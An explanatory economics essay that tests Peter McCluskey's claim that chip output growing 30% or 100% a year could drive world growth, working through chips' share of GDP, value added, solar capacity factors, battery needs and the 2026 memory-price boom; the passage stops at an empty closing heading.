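# Could solar power and batteries supply the energy for chip growth fast enough to drive the whole economy?

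## What is the argument about chips, energy and growth?

Semiconductors, or chips, do the calculations and store the data in every computer, and artificial intelligence runs on very large numbers of them. Some writers on AI think chip-making could expand fast enough to speed up the growth of the whole economy. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*), so any large acceleration would break with more than a century of experience. Critics reply that computers need electricity, and that power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Cheap solar panels and batteries are a possible way around that delay. Two writers covered most of this argument in a short exchange in January 2023.

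### Dourado's case, industry by industry

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado, then an economist at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, asked what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He started from the economist Robert Solow's 1987 quip that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Dourado thinks the quip still holds, and that the smartphone era has been the most stagnant period for American productivity in a century.

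His measure is total factor productivity, which he explained to City Journal (2024) as the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. In the United States it grew by about 2% a year from roughly 1920 to 1973, but by his figures only a little over half a percent a year in the early 2020s. Labour productivity, the more familiar measure, is real output per hour of work. The research organisation RAND splits labour productivity growth into three parts: better-qualified labour, more capital per worker, and total factor productivity. American labour productivity growth has slowed too, to about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half the pace of 1995–2004, according to Syverson (2026) in *Understanding AI and Productivity*.

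Dourado goes through the economy sector by sector and asks what AI would do to each, on the principle that only big sectors can move the total. In housing, land-use policy drives costs in the major cities, and the Internet did not even bring down the estate agents' commission of nearly 6%. In transport, he points to legal barriers such as the American ban on supersonic flight over land. By the figures he cites, the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of the industry's own dysfunction. Media is the only industry he is sure AI will disrupt, since it needs no environmental permits, but it makes up perhaps 2% of global GDP.

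He names deployment as the biggest challenge in energy. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a nuclear plant, a gas pipeline or a transmission line in the United States can expect years of delay, regulatory trouble, public opposition and lawsuits. He grants that AI might help engineers find a better battery chemistry or turbine design, but he knows of no reason to think it will solve the deployment problem. His claim is about rules, which can change. In *Eli Dourado*, a podcast episode about the essay, he told Jarvis that a larger effect on the physical industries was conceivable if the country stopped sabotaging them.

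He also admits to a poor record of predicting technology. As a teenager he watched a surfing clip play over a dial-up modem at one frame a second and concluded that online video would never work. But he says he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would add nothing meaningful to economic growth.

The data since then have not settled the matter. In February 2026, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson believed American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and the benefits of AI had started to appear. That month, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article carried by The Nightly, described AI as still largely invisible in the macroeconomic figures. Daly (2026), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank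 of San Francisco, called the effect uncertain in *The AI Moment*.

### McCluskey's reply

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, replied to Dourado in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where AI is often discussed. He agreed that better technology is not in itself a reason to expect faster growth. He based his argument on chips alone and assumed, for the sake of argument, that productivity would stay mostly stagnant in all the big sectors on Dourado's list.

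*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) found that many growth models predict explosive growth if capital can substitute for labour, and McCluskey drew on this finding. The mechanism is a loop between output and population. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas and did more work, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. McCluskey argued that if software can do most of what workers do, computers function as part of the population, and a society can build computers far faster than it can raise children. AI would have to match people only at enough widely used tasks, and he gave driving as an early example.

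He used the world's computing capacity as a rough gauge of this machine population, citing estimates by AI Impacts, a research group. *Global computing capacity*, apparently the source he meant, estimates that the world's computers could perform perhaps 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2015. A middling estimate for one human brain is 10¹⁸, so all the hardware on Earth equalled between 200 and 1,500 extra minds, though the most generous assumptions give 50 million. AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date. On the page's figures for growth, capacity that started at 1,500 minds and grew by 25% a year would match a population of eight billion in about 2085. At 86% a year, the pace of specialised hardware between 1986 and 2007, it would do so in about 2040.

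McCluskey then asked how fast the semiconductor industry would have to grow to become, by itself, the main driver of faster growth. He answered that 30% a year would do it around 2040 and 100% a year around 2030. He found both scenarios plausible and thought most investors were dismissing them as too unusual to consider. Demand would come from AI entertainment, personal assistants, therapists, yoga instructors and personal chefs. Energy use would have to rise. He disagreed "a bit" with Dourado about energy, because he thought solar and battery productivity was improving nicely and the United States probably cared enough to clear the roadblocks. If it did not, he thought China would likely take over as the leader in growth.

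Dourado's essay is about productivity and McCluskey's scenarios are about GDP, so the two men are partly talking about different things. An economy can raise its GDP, and its output per hour of human work, just by adding more computers, even if hospitals and builders become no more efficient. So Dourado could be right about every sector he lists, and McCluskey could still be right about growth.

For that to happen, chip output must grow fast enough for long enough, the growth must count in GDP, and someone must supply the electricity. In McCluskey's version, solar panels and batteries must be able to supply it. If solar fell short, gas or nuclear plants could in principle power the chips instead, but Dourado's complaint about permits and lawsuits applies to them too.

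### From chips to GDP

Growth at a steady percentage compounds, because each year's growth builds on the last. A quantity growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3%, 2.6 years at 30%, and one year at 100%. Growth of 30% a year from 2023 to 2040 multiplies an industry by about 86, and growth of 100% a year from 2023 to 2030 multiplies it by 128. In both of McCluskey's scenarios, then, the industry grows to around a hundred times its 2023 size, and the main difference is how soon. He did not set out the arithmetic behind his dates, and whether a hundredfold expansion is the right amount depends on the industry's initial share of GDP.

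His 30% applies to one industry, whereas Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year.

An industry's contribution to GDP is smaller than its sales, because GDP counts only value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a chip-maker buys $40 of wafers, chemicals and electricity and sells a chip for $100 to a computer-maker, which sells the finished computer for $130. The two firms' sales add up to $230, but this counts the chip twice. The chip-maker's value added is $60 and the computer-maker's is $30. Adding the suppliers' $40 gives $130, the price of the computer.

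Price changes can also make growth figures misleading. Nominal growth is measured in current dollars, while real growth excludes changes in prices. The two can differ greatly for chips. *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, a forecast by the consultancy Creative Strategies, projects that the industry's revenue will rise by about 260% from 2025 to 2028, while the number of chips it ships will rise by only 25–30%. Nearly all the difference comes from a higher average price per chip. Neither figure measures real growth exactly, because a chip in 2028 may do several times the work of its predecessor, and statisticians try to count that improvement as extra quantity.

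An industry's contribution to economic growth is its share of GDP, measured by value added, multiplied by its real growth rate. An industry that makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 30% adds 0.3 percentage points to economic growth. If it made up 10% of GDP, the same growth would add 3 points, about as much as the whole world economy normally grows in a year.

The chip industry's share of GDP could easily shrink even as its output grows. Answering questions on a forum under the username elidourado, Dourado noted that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of GDP, while slow ones take up more of it. If chip output doubles in a year and prices halve, total spending on chips stays the same, and the industry's share of a growing economy falls. If prices fall by only a quarter, spending rises by half. McCluskey's scenarios require the second kind of market, in which people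 want so much more computing as it gets cheaper that their total spending on it keeps rising. He guesses that this will happen, and gives digital therapists and yoga instructors as examples of what people might buy.

A related objection is that adding chips may not raise productivity in proportion. The essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. It attributes this to "weak links", the slow steps in a chain of work that hold up the fast ones. McCluskey discussed this idea in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), where he predicted that by about 2030 AI and robots would outdo people at the tasks that growth requires, and that by 2040 the economy would be growing by at least 30% a year. He expects weak links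 to remain after 2030, but wrote that they will mostly not involve human labour and will look more like limits on energy. Energy therefore matters more in his argument than it did in 2023, when he treated it as a manageable obstacle.

### From sunlight to chips

Power is the rate at which a device uses or produces energy, so energy is power multiplied by time. A kettle that draws 2 kilowatts (kW) for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 10-watt bulb uses the same amount of energy in ten hours, and so adds the same amount to the electricity bill, although the kettle draws 200 times as much power.

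Chips in a busy data centre run day and night, more like the bulb than the kettle. A house with a constant draw of 1 kW uses 24 kWh a day, or 8,760 kWh a year. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) uses as much as a million such houses, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* starts from that ambition. The infrastructure produced in one year would draw 52 GW and, if it ran without pause, use about 456 TWh a year.

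Solar panels rarely produce their maximum output, because they get no sun at night and only weak sun for much of the day. Their capacity factor, which is their average output divided by their maximum output, is about 20%. The house with the constant 1 kW load would therefore need 5 kW of panels to produce as much energy as it uses over a year. Similarly, the 52 GW from Altman's factory would need 260 GW of panels, and another 260 GW the year after.

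Even then the supply would match the demand only on average. Firm power is electricity available at every hour, to a stated reliability. A reliability of 99% allows 88 hours a year without supply, and 99.9% allows about nine. The house needs 14 kWh of storage, roughly one wall-mounted home battery, to get through a 14-hour night. In a cloudy week when the panels yield half their usual energy, the house falls 84 kWh short, which is six batteries' worth. The owner could buy the extra batteries and leave them nearly idle for most of the year, double the panels and waste much of their output in good weather, or keep a generator. For the gigawatt data centre these amounts are a million times larger, so it needs 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries for an ordinary night.

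How much of this spare equipment anyone can afford depends on its price, and Dourado's view on prices is closer to McCluskey's than his essay suggests. In the same forum answers, he described how long solar prices can keep falling as "a very important question". He thought that if they fall far enough, it might make sense to put solar on every roof and to run industry from panels that never connect to the grid. A data centre with its own panels and batteries would need no new transmission line, which removes one of the obstacles in his essay. It would still need a lot of land and permission to build on it.

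## How fast would chip output have to grow to drive growth in the whole economy?

Chip sales are very small relative to world GDP, so even fast growth in the industry adds little to the total at first. Buyers spent $795.6 billion on chips in 2025, according to *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) by World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an organisation of chip companies that compiles the industry's shipment figures. World GDP that year was $118.35 trillion, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, so chip sales were equal to 0.67% of GDP.

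Since contribution is share multiplied by growth, dividing one percentage point by the share, rounded up to 0.7%, gives the growth that would add that point in a single year:

growth needed = 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43, or 143%

Chip output would have to grow to almost two and a half times its current level in a year to raise world growth from 3% to about 4%. Doubling output in that time would add only 0.7 percentage points. To add three points, output would have to grow by about 430% in a year.

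The ratio was even lower when McCluskey wrote his comment in January 2023. The sales figures for the earlier years in the table below come from three publications by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade group: *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 3.2% in 2022 Despite Second-Half Slowdown* (2023), the yearly factbook (SIA, 2024) and, for 2024, *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026).

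| Year | Chip sales (billion dollars) | World GDP (trillion dollars) | Sales as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 573.5 | 102.9 | 0.56 |
| 2023 | 526.9 | 107.3 | 0.49 |
| 2024 | 630.5 | 111.7 | 0.56 |
| 2025 | 795.6 | 118.4 | 0.67 |

Sales fell in 2023, and the 2024 recovery only returned the ratio to its earlier level, so all of the net rise came in 2025. SIA's first total for 2025 was $791.7 billion, and the consultancy Gartner (2026) reports $809 billion, but the ratio stays within 0.67–0.68% with either figure.

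### From sales to value added

Dividing chip sales by GDP overstates the industry's share, because GDP counts only value added. The trade association SEMI put the market for chip-making materials, which chip-makers buy from other industries, at $73.2 billion in 2025. Subtracting this from chip sales leaves $722 billion, or 0.61% of world GDP.

That figure is an upper limit, because chip-makers also buy electricity, design software, repairs, freight and legal advice. If these purchases were equal to another quarter of sales, value added would be about two-thirds of sales, or 0.45% of world GDP in 2025 and 0.37% in 2022. The quarter is a guess, and the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. At 0.45%, chip output would have to grow by about 220% in a year to contribute one percentage point to world GDP growth.

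Two very large payments do not need to be subtracted. Nvidia designs chips and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, but that money stays within the chip industry because both companies belong to it. Chip-makers also spent $135.1 billion on manufacturing equipment in 2025, according to SEMI (2026). National accounts treat this equipment as investment, and GDP is calculated without deducting wear on it. The sales figures leave out chips that a company designs for its own products, such as the processors in Apple's phones, so the industry is somewhat larger than its recorded sales.

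### How the share rises

McCluskey's scenarios do not depend on one year of enormous growth, because an industry that outgrows the rest of the economy takes up a larger share of it every year, and the same growth rate then adds more to GDP growth. If chips account for $5.60 of a $1,000 economy and grow by 30% while everything else grows by 3%, a year later they account for $7.28 out of about $1,031.50. Their share has risen from 0.56% to 0.71%, so another year of 30% growth will add a quarter more to GDP growth than the first did.

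In general, the ratio of chips to everything else is multiplied each year by (1 + *g*) / 1.03, where *g* is the growth rate of chip output. That is 1.26 in the 30% scenario and 1.94 in the 100% scenario. If *s*₀ is the share at the start and *s*ₙ the share after *n* years, then:

*s*ₙ / (1 − *s*ₙ) = *s*₀ / (1 − *s*₀) × ((1 + *g*) / 1.03)ⁿ

contribution in the following year = *g* × *s*ₙ

The 3% growth rate for the rest of the economy is close to current world growth, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected at 3.2% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026. The table below starts from the 2022 ratio of chip sales to GDP, which slightly overstates the industry's size, and holds prices fixed. Each row gives chips' share of GDP in the previous year, then their contribution to growth in the current year. That contribution is the share multiplied by the growth rate of chip output,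 so the two numbers are equal in the 100% scenario.

| Year | 30% scenario: share of GDP the year before (%) | 30% scenario: points added | 100% scenario: share the year before (%), and points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 2027 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 2028 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| 2029 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 23.1 |
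| 2030 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 36.8 |
| 2031 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 53.1 |
| 2032 | 4.4 | 1.3 | – |
| 2033 | 5.4 | 1.6 | – |
| 2034 | 6.8 | 2.0 | – |
| 2035 | 8.4 | 2.5 | – |
| 2036 | 10.4 | 3.1 | – |
| 2037 | 12.7 | 3.8 | – |
| 2038 | 15.6 | 4.7 | – |
| 2039 | 18.9 | 5.7 | – |
| 2040 | 22.7 | 6.8 | – |
| 2041 | 27.0 | 8.1 | – |
| 2042 | 31.9 | 9.6 | – |
| 2043 | 37.1 | 11.1 | – |

If chip output grows 30% a year, it first adds one percentage point to world economic growth in 2031, three points in 2036 and ten in 2043. At 100% a year, it reaches those levels in 2024, 2026 and 2028. In the 30% scenario, chip growth would barely show in the GDP figures for most of the 2020s, even though few large industries have ever sustained such fast growth.

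World growth rises by slightly less than the percentage points in the table, because chips are replacing part of the economy that would have grown by 3% anyway. In the 30% scenario, the world economy grows by 5.8% in 2036 and 9.1% in 2040.

### Testing McCluskey's dates

McCluskey's dates for chips to become "the main driver of faster growth" were around 2040 if chip output grows 30% a year and around 2030 if it grows 100%. "Main driver" can naturally be read as contributing more to growth than everything else combined. If the rest of the economy grows 3% a year, chips growing at 30% pass that point when they exceed 9.1% of GDP, since 9.1% × 30% and 90.9% × 3% both equal 2.7 points. At 100% a year, a share of 2.9% is enough. In the table, chips reach these shares in 2036 and 2026, the same years in which they first add three points to growth. By this definition, both of McCluskey's dates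 are about four years too late.

Using value added instead of sales explains only part of the gap. Starting from 0.37% of GDP in 2022, the three-point year becomes 2038 in the 30% scenario and 2027 in the 100% scenario. Matching his dates would require a 2022 share of 0.21% in the 30% scenario and 0.03% in the 100% scenario, so no single starting share can produce both dates.

No higher threshold gives both dates either. In the table, chip output growing 30% a year adds about 7 percentage points to economic growth in 2040, which would triple the world economy's normal growth rate. At 100% a year, it adds about 37 points in 2030, which would multiply the normal rate by about thirteen.

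A threshold based on size fits McCluskey's dates better. Starting from the end of 2022, a hundredfold expansion would take 17.6 years at 30% annual growth, ending in 2040, and 6.6 years at 100%, ending in 2029. A hundred times the chip sales of 2022 is $57 trillion, more than half of that year's world GDP. McCluskey may have had in mind an industry that rivals the rest of the economy in size, which is a much stricter condition than adding three points to growth. Or he may have rounded to the nearest decade, since he wrote "around".

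His other measure, computing capacity counted in human minds, fits worse. By AI Impacts' figures, capacity growing by 30% a year would not match the human population until about 2074.

His dates look better now than they did in 2023, because the industry has grown more slowly than either scenario required. Sales at constant prices would have had to reach $1.26 trillion in 2025 to stay on the 30% path, and $4.6 trillion to stay on the 100% path. Actual sales grew by about 11.5% a year from 2022 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The next table compares both scenarios starting from 2025 with the same scenarios starting from 2022.

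| Starting point | Chips first add 1, 3 and 10 points at 30% a year | Chips first add 1, 3 and 10 points at 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, sales (0.56% of GDP) | 2031, 2036, 2043 | 2024, 2026, 2028 |
| 2022, estimated value added (0.37%) | 2033, 2038, 2045 | 2025, 2027, 2029 |
| 2025, sales (0.67%) | 2033, 2039, 2045 | 2027, 2029, 2031 |
| 2025, estimated value added (0.45%) | 2035, 2040, 2047 | 2028, 2029, 2031 |

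With the 2025 estimate of value added, the three-point year is 2040 at 30% growth and 2029 at 100%, almost exactly what McCluskey wrote. The match is partly luck, but his dates are a fair guide for anyone who thinks the rapid growth is only now beginning. Choosing between sales and value added shifts the dates by at most two years, whereas raising the growth rate from 30% to 100% brings the three-point year forward by about a decade.

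The same formula also gives the growth rate required for a chosen date. For chips to add three percentage points to world growth in 2030, their output would have to grow by 67–78% a year from 2025. The required rate is 37–41% a year for 2035, 27–30% for 2040, and 18–20% for 2050. In each range, the lower figure is based on sales and the higher one on estimated value added.

### The industry's record

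Over the long run, chip sales have grown about a third as fast as in McCluskey's slower scenario. TechInsights calculated in *The Semiconductor Industry's Trillion-Dollar Milestone* (2026) that sales grew an average of 10.1% a year from 1979 to 2026, including its own forecast for 2026. If sales grew 10% a year from 2025, chips would not add three percentage points to world growth until around 2090.

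That average is high mostly because of fast growth in the early decades. SIA's factbook shows sales rising from $139.0 billion in 2001 to $526.9 billion in 2023, or about 6% a year, and SIA (2018) put growth since 1997 at 5% a year. The market for integrated circuits, which make up most of chip sales, grew by 13.6% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2009, according to Design & Reuse's *IC Market CAGR Rebounds But Growth Remains Below 30-Year Average*.

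All these figures are in current dollars, while the scenarios are about output. The sales record is still the fair comparison, because the year-by-year table holds prices fixed, so its sales grow as fast as its output.

Chip sales have grown by 30% a year before, but never for long. Their best run came with the personal computer, when they grew by 34% a year, from about $60 billion in 1992 to $144 billion in 1995. From that peak to 2025 they grew by about 6% a year. The integrated-circuit market grew by 35% in 2000, but in 2001 the whole industry had its steepest fall up to then. WSTS's *Worldwide Semiconductor Market to increase +32.7 percent in 2010* estimated growth of nearly a third for that year, but much of that was recovery from a 9% fall in 2009. Across 2009 and 2010, sales grew by about 10% a year.

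People in the industry have found these swings hard to interpret. In November 2002 Jerry Sanders, the chairman of the chip-maker AMD, called 2000 a bubble that had pushed the industry's compound growth rate above 16% (Vision Systems Design, *SIA projects double digit growth for global semiconductor sales*, 2002). He expected 8–10% growth from then on, which proved too high for the next two decades.

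If chip output grew 30% a year from 2022, it would take thirteen years for chips to add three percentage points to economic growth. No run of growth on record comes close to that, and a boom of two or three years is not evidence that such a run has begun. WSTS expects chip sales to more than double in 2026, which would be a record, largely because of higher memory prices, according to Libnanews' *WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026).

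Chip sales rose by 70% between 2018 and 2025, while the number of chips shipped barely changed. Shipments passed one trillion for the first time in 2018, according to an SIA announcement reported in I-Connect007's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 13.7% to $468.8B in 2018*. In 2025 they were about 1.05 trillion, at an average price of 74 cents, according to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*. Shipments had once grown by about 10% a year over the long run, according to siliconindia's *Historical Trends*.

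The gap between growth in chip revenue and growth in silicon volume was narrower in earlier booms. In 2017 chip revenue rose by 22%, chip shipments by 13% and the volume of silicon by 10%, according to SEMI. In 2025 chip sales rose by 26%, but Deloitte cites an estimate that shipments of silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make chips, rose by only 5.4%.

Counting units or wafers misses improvements in the chips themselves. Deloitte estimates that fewer than 20 million AI chips, out of roughly a trillion chips of all kinds, will bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026. Real output grew more in 2025 than the wafer count did, because more of the silicon went into advanced processors. How that growth compares with the 26% rise in sales depends on how much of the increase in prices was due to better chips, which is hard to measure.

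### Where the calculation breaks down

If chip output kept growing at these rates, chips would eventually make up almost the whole economy. They pass half of GDP in 2030 in the 100% scenario and in the mid-2040s in the 30% scenario. In the 30% scenario, world growth then climbs towards 30% a year, because the slower-growing industries make up less and less of the total. More than half of the world's income would go to the people who make chips and own the factories. The rest of the economy would keep growing by 3% a year, unaffected by the growth in chips.

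The table's result comes from valuing every chip at its 2022 price, however many the industry makes. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that price for 256 times as many chips, the output after eight doublings by 2030. If output instead doubled every year while the price of a given chip fell by 40% a year and other prices stayed the same, chip sales would grow by 20% a year (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). By 2029, chips would make up about 1.6% of GDP at current prices, compared with 37% in the table, and doubling their output again in 2030 would add about 1.6 percentage points to economic growth.

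Many statistical offices avoid the problem by updating the prices they use every year, so that an industry's weight follows what buyers currently spend on it. The choice of prices makes little difference to world growth for a year or two, because the industry is so small, but it determines the result once the industry has grown a hundredfold. At 30% growth a year, the industry needs to be only 3.3% of the economy to add one percentage point to world growth, but a third of the economy to add ten. The estimated dates for one point are therefore much more reliable than those for ten.

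The assumption that everything else grows by 3% a year also fails, because chip-makers buy their machines and materials from other industries. If those purchases kept pace with chip output, five doublings of output from 2025 would raise yearly spending on chip-making equipment from $135 billion to $4.3 trillion, and spending on materials from $73 billion to $2.3 trillion. Suppliers could not deliver that while growing by 3% a year. They would have to grow faster, adding growth that the table leaves out, or chip-makers would have to wait for them.

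## Does the chip boom of 2026 show this already happening?

In current dollars, chip sales are growing faster in 2026 than McCluskey's 100% scenario requires. Libnanews reported that on 1 December WSTS forecast a rise of 126.6% in 2026, to $1.803 trillion, and another 44.1% in 2027, to $2.599 trillion. Sales in 2026 would equal about 1.5% of the previous year's world GDP, up from 0.67% in 2025. But most of the increase comes from higher prices, which don't count toward real growth.

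The forecast depends heavily on memory chips, which store data. Logic chips, which include the processors that run AI software, come a distant second. The table's row for other chips is the total minus memory and logic.

| Chip sales (billion dollars) | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Change in 2026 | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230.0 | 1,023.3 | +345% | 1,534.8 |
| Logic | 299.5 | 464.5 | +55% | 690.7 |
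| Other chips | 266.1 | 315.4 | +19% | 373.1 |
| All chips | 795.6 | 1,803.2 | +127% | 2,598.6 |

Memory brings in $793 billion of the extra $1,008 billion in 2026. Without it, sales would rise by 38%.

The industry made two-thirds of its forecast 2026 sales in the first three quarters. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) reports sales of $702 billion in the first half of the year, 102% more than a year earlier. *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reports third-quarter sales of $517.7 billion. To meet the forecast, the industry has to sell about $584 billion of chips in the fourth quarter. That would be 13% more than in the third quarter, when sales grew 24% from the second.

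The 44% growth forecast for 2027 also requires less new growth than it seems to. Sales rose so much during 2026 that if they stayed at the fourth-quarter level of $584 billion, the 2027 total would be $2.33 trillion, 29% above 2026. To reach the forecast, quarterly sales in 2027 need to average only 11% more than in the fourth quarter of 2026.

### How much of the rise is physical output?

Forecasts of memory revenue for 2026 rose too quickly for new factories to explain the increase. In February the research firm TrendForce expected $552 billion, according to Evertiq's *AI boom set to push memory revenues far beyond foundry market* (2026). By June, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecast growth of around 250%, to roughly $800 billion. By December the forecast was more than $1 trillion. A chip factory takes years to build, so memory makers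 could not have added much capacity in those ten months, and most of the upward revision must reflect higher prices.

Gartner's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much more memory the industry is making. The two main kinds are DRAM, the working memory that a processor uses while it runs, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. In April, Gartner expected DRAM prices to rise by 125% in 2026, NAND prices to rise by 234% and total memory revenue to triple, as Network World's *AI is turning the semiconductor market into a $1.6 trillion industry* (2026) recounts. The revenue growth rates in its August forecast imply that DRAM made up about 73% of memory revenue in 2025. Weighting the April price forecasts accordingly gives:

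average price = 0.73 × 2.25 + 0.27 × 3.34 = 2.54 times the 2025 level

quantity = 3 ÷ 2.54 = 1.18 times the 2025 level

Gartner's April forecast therefore implied about 18% more memory, measured by data capacity. "Triple" is a round number, so the increase would be 14% if the multiple were 2.9 and 22% if it were 3.1.

By August, Gartner expected DRAM revenue to grow by 247% and NAND revenue by 372%, according to IT-Online (2026). Dividing these by the April price forecasts would give 54% more DRAM and 41% more NAND. These volume estimates are almost certainly too high, because the higher revenue forecasts probably reflect price rises after April.

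The amount of silicon that chip-makers use is a more direct physical measure. SEMI (2026) reported that manufacturers shipped 13.1% more wafer area in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, 7.4% more in the second and 13.4% more in the third. Over the nine months, wafer area grew by 11%, about twice the 5.8% that SEMI recorded for 2025, while chip sales grew by about 119%. The industry sold about $115 of chips per square inch of silicon shipped, up from $58 a year earlier.

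Wafer area doesn't reflect improvements in the chips themselves, so part of that extra $57 may be real growth in output. The wafer figure also includes wafers that chip-makers have bought but not yet turned into chips.

Sales are a better guide to output for other chips than for memory. Many of these other chips come from foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. TrendForce told Evertiq that foundry prices move less than memory prices because long-term contracts largely govern them. Gartner forecast in August that non-memory revenue would grow by 21.9% in 2026, well below the 38% implied by WSTS's later forecast. Both figures include some price rises. The research firm Omdia attributed the industry's revenue growth mainly to higher average selling prices, not to more units, according to Evertiq's *Omdia lifts 2026 semiconductor outlook as AI-driven memory constraints intensify*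 (2026).

The next table gives four estimates of real output growth from these figures, weighting memory and other chips by their 2025 sales. The last column shows each estimate multiplied by the industry's 2025 share of world GDP, using 0.45% for estimated value added and 0.67% for sales.

| Assumption | Memory output | Other chips | All chips | Points added to world growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
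| Output grows only as fast as wafer area | +11% | +11% | +11% | 0.05–0.07 |
| Gartner's growth for other chips | +18% | +22% | +21% | 0.09–0.14 |
| WSTS's growth for other chips | +18% | +38% | +32% | 0.14–0.22 |
| The same, with logic prices down 20% for equal performance | +18% | +58% | +47% | 0.21–0.31 |

The two middle rows are the most plausible. Real growth in them is roughly 20–30%, so extra output accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of the extra sales. The last row allows for processors that do more work for the same money. Its 20% is illustrative, but rapid improvement in AI processors could make it realistic.

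On these estimates, chip output is growing at roughly the pace of McCluskey's 30% scenario, far slower than in his 100% scenario. If all of the 126.6% were real growth, the industry would add as much as 0.85 percentage points to world growth in 2026, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 on the middle estimates.

### What reaches GDP

When memory prices rise and output does not, memory makers earn more and their customers pay more, but real GDP does not rise. It may fall a little if high prices stop people from making or buying other things. In April Gartner predicted that rising memory prices would "destroy, or at least delay" demand outside AI into 2028, according to Network World. Phone-makers face higher costs while their shipments stay roughly flat, according to Evertiq. Some of the extra output that AI data centres buy therefore comes at the expense of other products.

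High prices can still raise the industry's measured contribution to growth the following year, where statistical offices annually update the prices they use. A 20% rise in chip output in 2027 would add about 0.3 percentage points to world growth if chip sales were 1.5% of GDP, compared with 0.13 points at their 2025 share. The physical growth is the same in both cases, but the larger figure reflects how much buyers will pay for each extra chip during a shortage.

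Estimates for a single country also depend on how they treat imports. GDP measures what a country produces, but it is usually calculated from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose an American company spends $100 on data centres one year and $150 the next, with 70% going on imported equipment each year. Investment rises by $50 and imports by $35, so GDP rises by $15. In an economy of $10,000, AI investment adds 0.5 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.15 points after. Headlines that credit AI with a large share of American growth often use the first figure, which measures the growth in spending rather than the growth in American production that the spending supports.

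The difference matters a great deal in 2026 because much of the spending is American, while much of the manufacturing happens elsewhere. WSTS expects chip sales in the Americas to rise by 160% in 2026, to $666.5 billion (EconoTimes, *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). That is about $410 billion more than in 2025, or two-fifths of the worldwide increase. These regional figures show where the industry sells its chips, not where it makes them. Taiwan has more than 78% of the global foundry market (Tung, *Taiwan at the Core*, 2026).

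Subtracting imports can also remove too much. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the price of an imported server may include payment for that work. Subtracting the full price then removes some American value added, unless the accounts record the same amount elsewhere as an export.

Imports don't reduce the total for the world as a whole, because one country's imports are another's exports. The $35 in the example is income for the countries that make the equipment, so if chips are already driving growth anywhere, it should be in Taiwan and South Korea.

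### Taiwan and South Korea as a test

A country that specialises in chips can show what might happen if the industry became a large part of the world economy. In the 30% scenario, chips do not reach 15% of world GDP until the late 2030s. In a country where they already make up 15% of GDP, a 20–30% rise in chip output would add 3 to 4.5 percentage points to GDP growth in a single year, which should be easy to see in the national figures.

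The relevant figures are for real GDP, especially in South Korea, which specialises in memory. Suppose a country has a GDP of $100, of which memory makes up $10. If memory output rises by 18%, as in the estimate above, its value rises by 345%, as in the WSTS forecast, and nothing else changes, then GDP in current dollars rises from $100 to $134.50, while real GDP rises by only 1.8%. The country has produced only slightly more, but it is much richer because it can now buy several times as many imports with each memory chip it exports.

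Taiwan is a better test than South Korea because its foundries sell largely at contract prices, so growth in its chip revenue should be closer to growth in its chip output. A fast rise in Taiwan's real GDP would therefore be stronger evidence than South Korea's record export earnings.

Growth in either country wouldn't prove that the whole world can do the same. Both can sell far more chips than their own residents need, because American companies are buying them, and both can import the machines and materials they lack, but the world as a whole has no outside customers or suppliers. A boom in Taiwan would show that a large, fast-growing chip industry can raise an economy's growth rate if foreigners buy the chips.

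### What a fall in memory prices would undo

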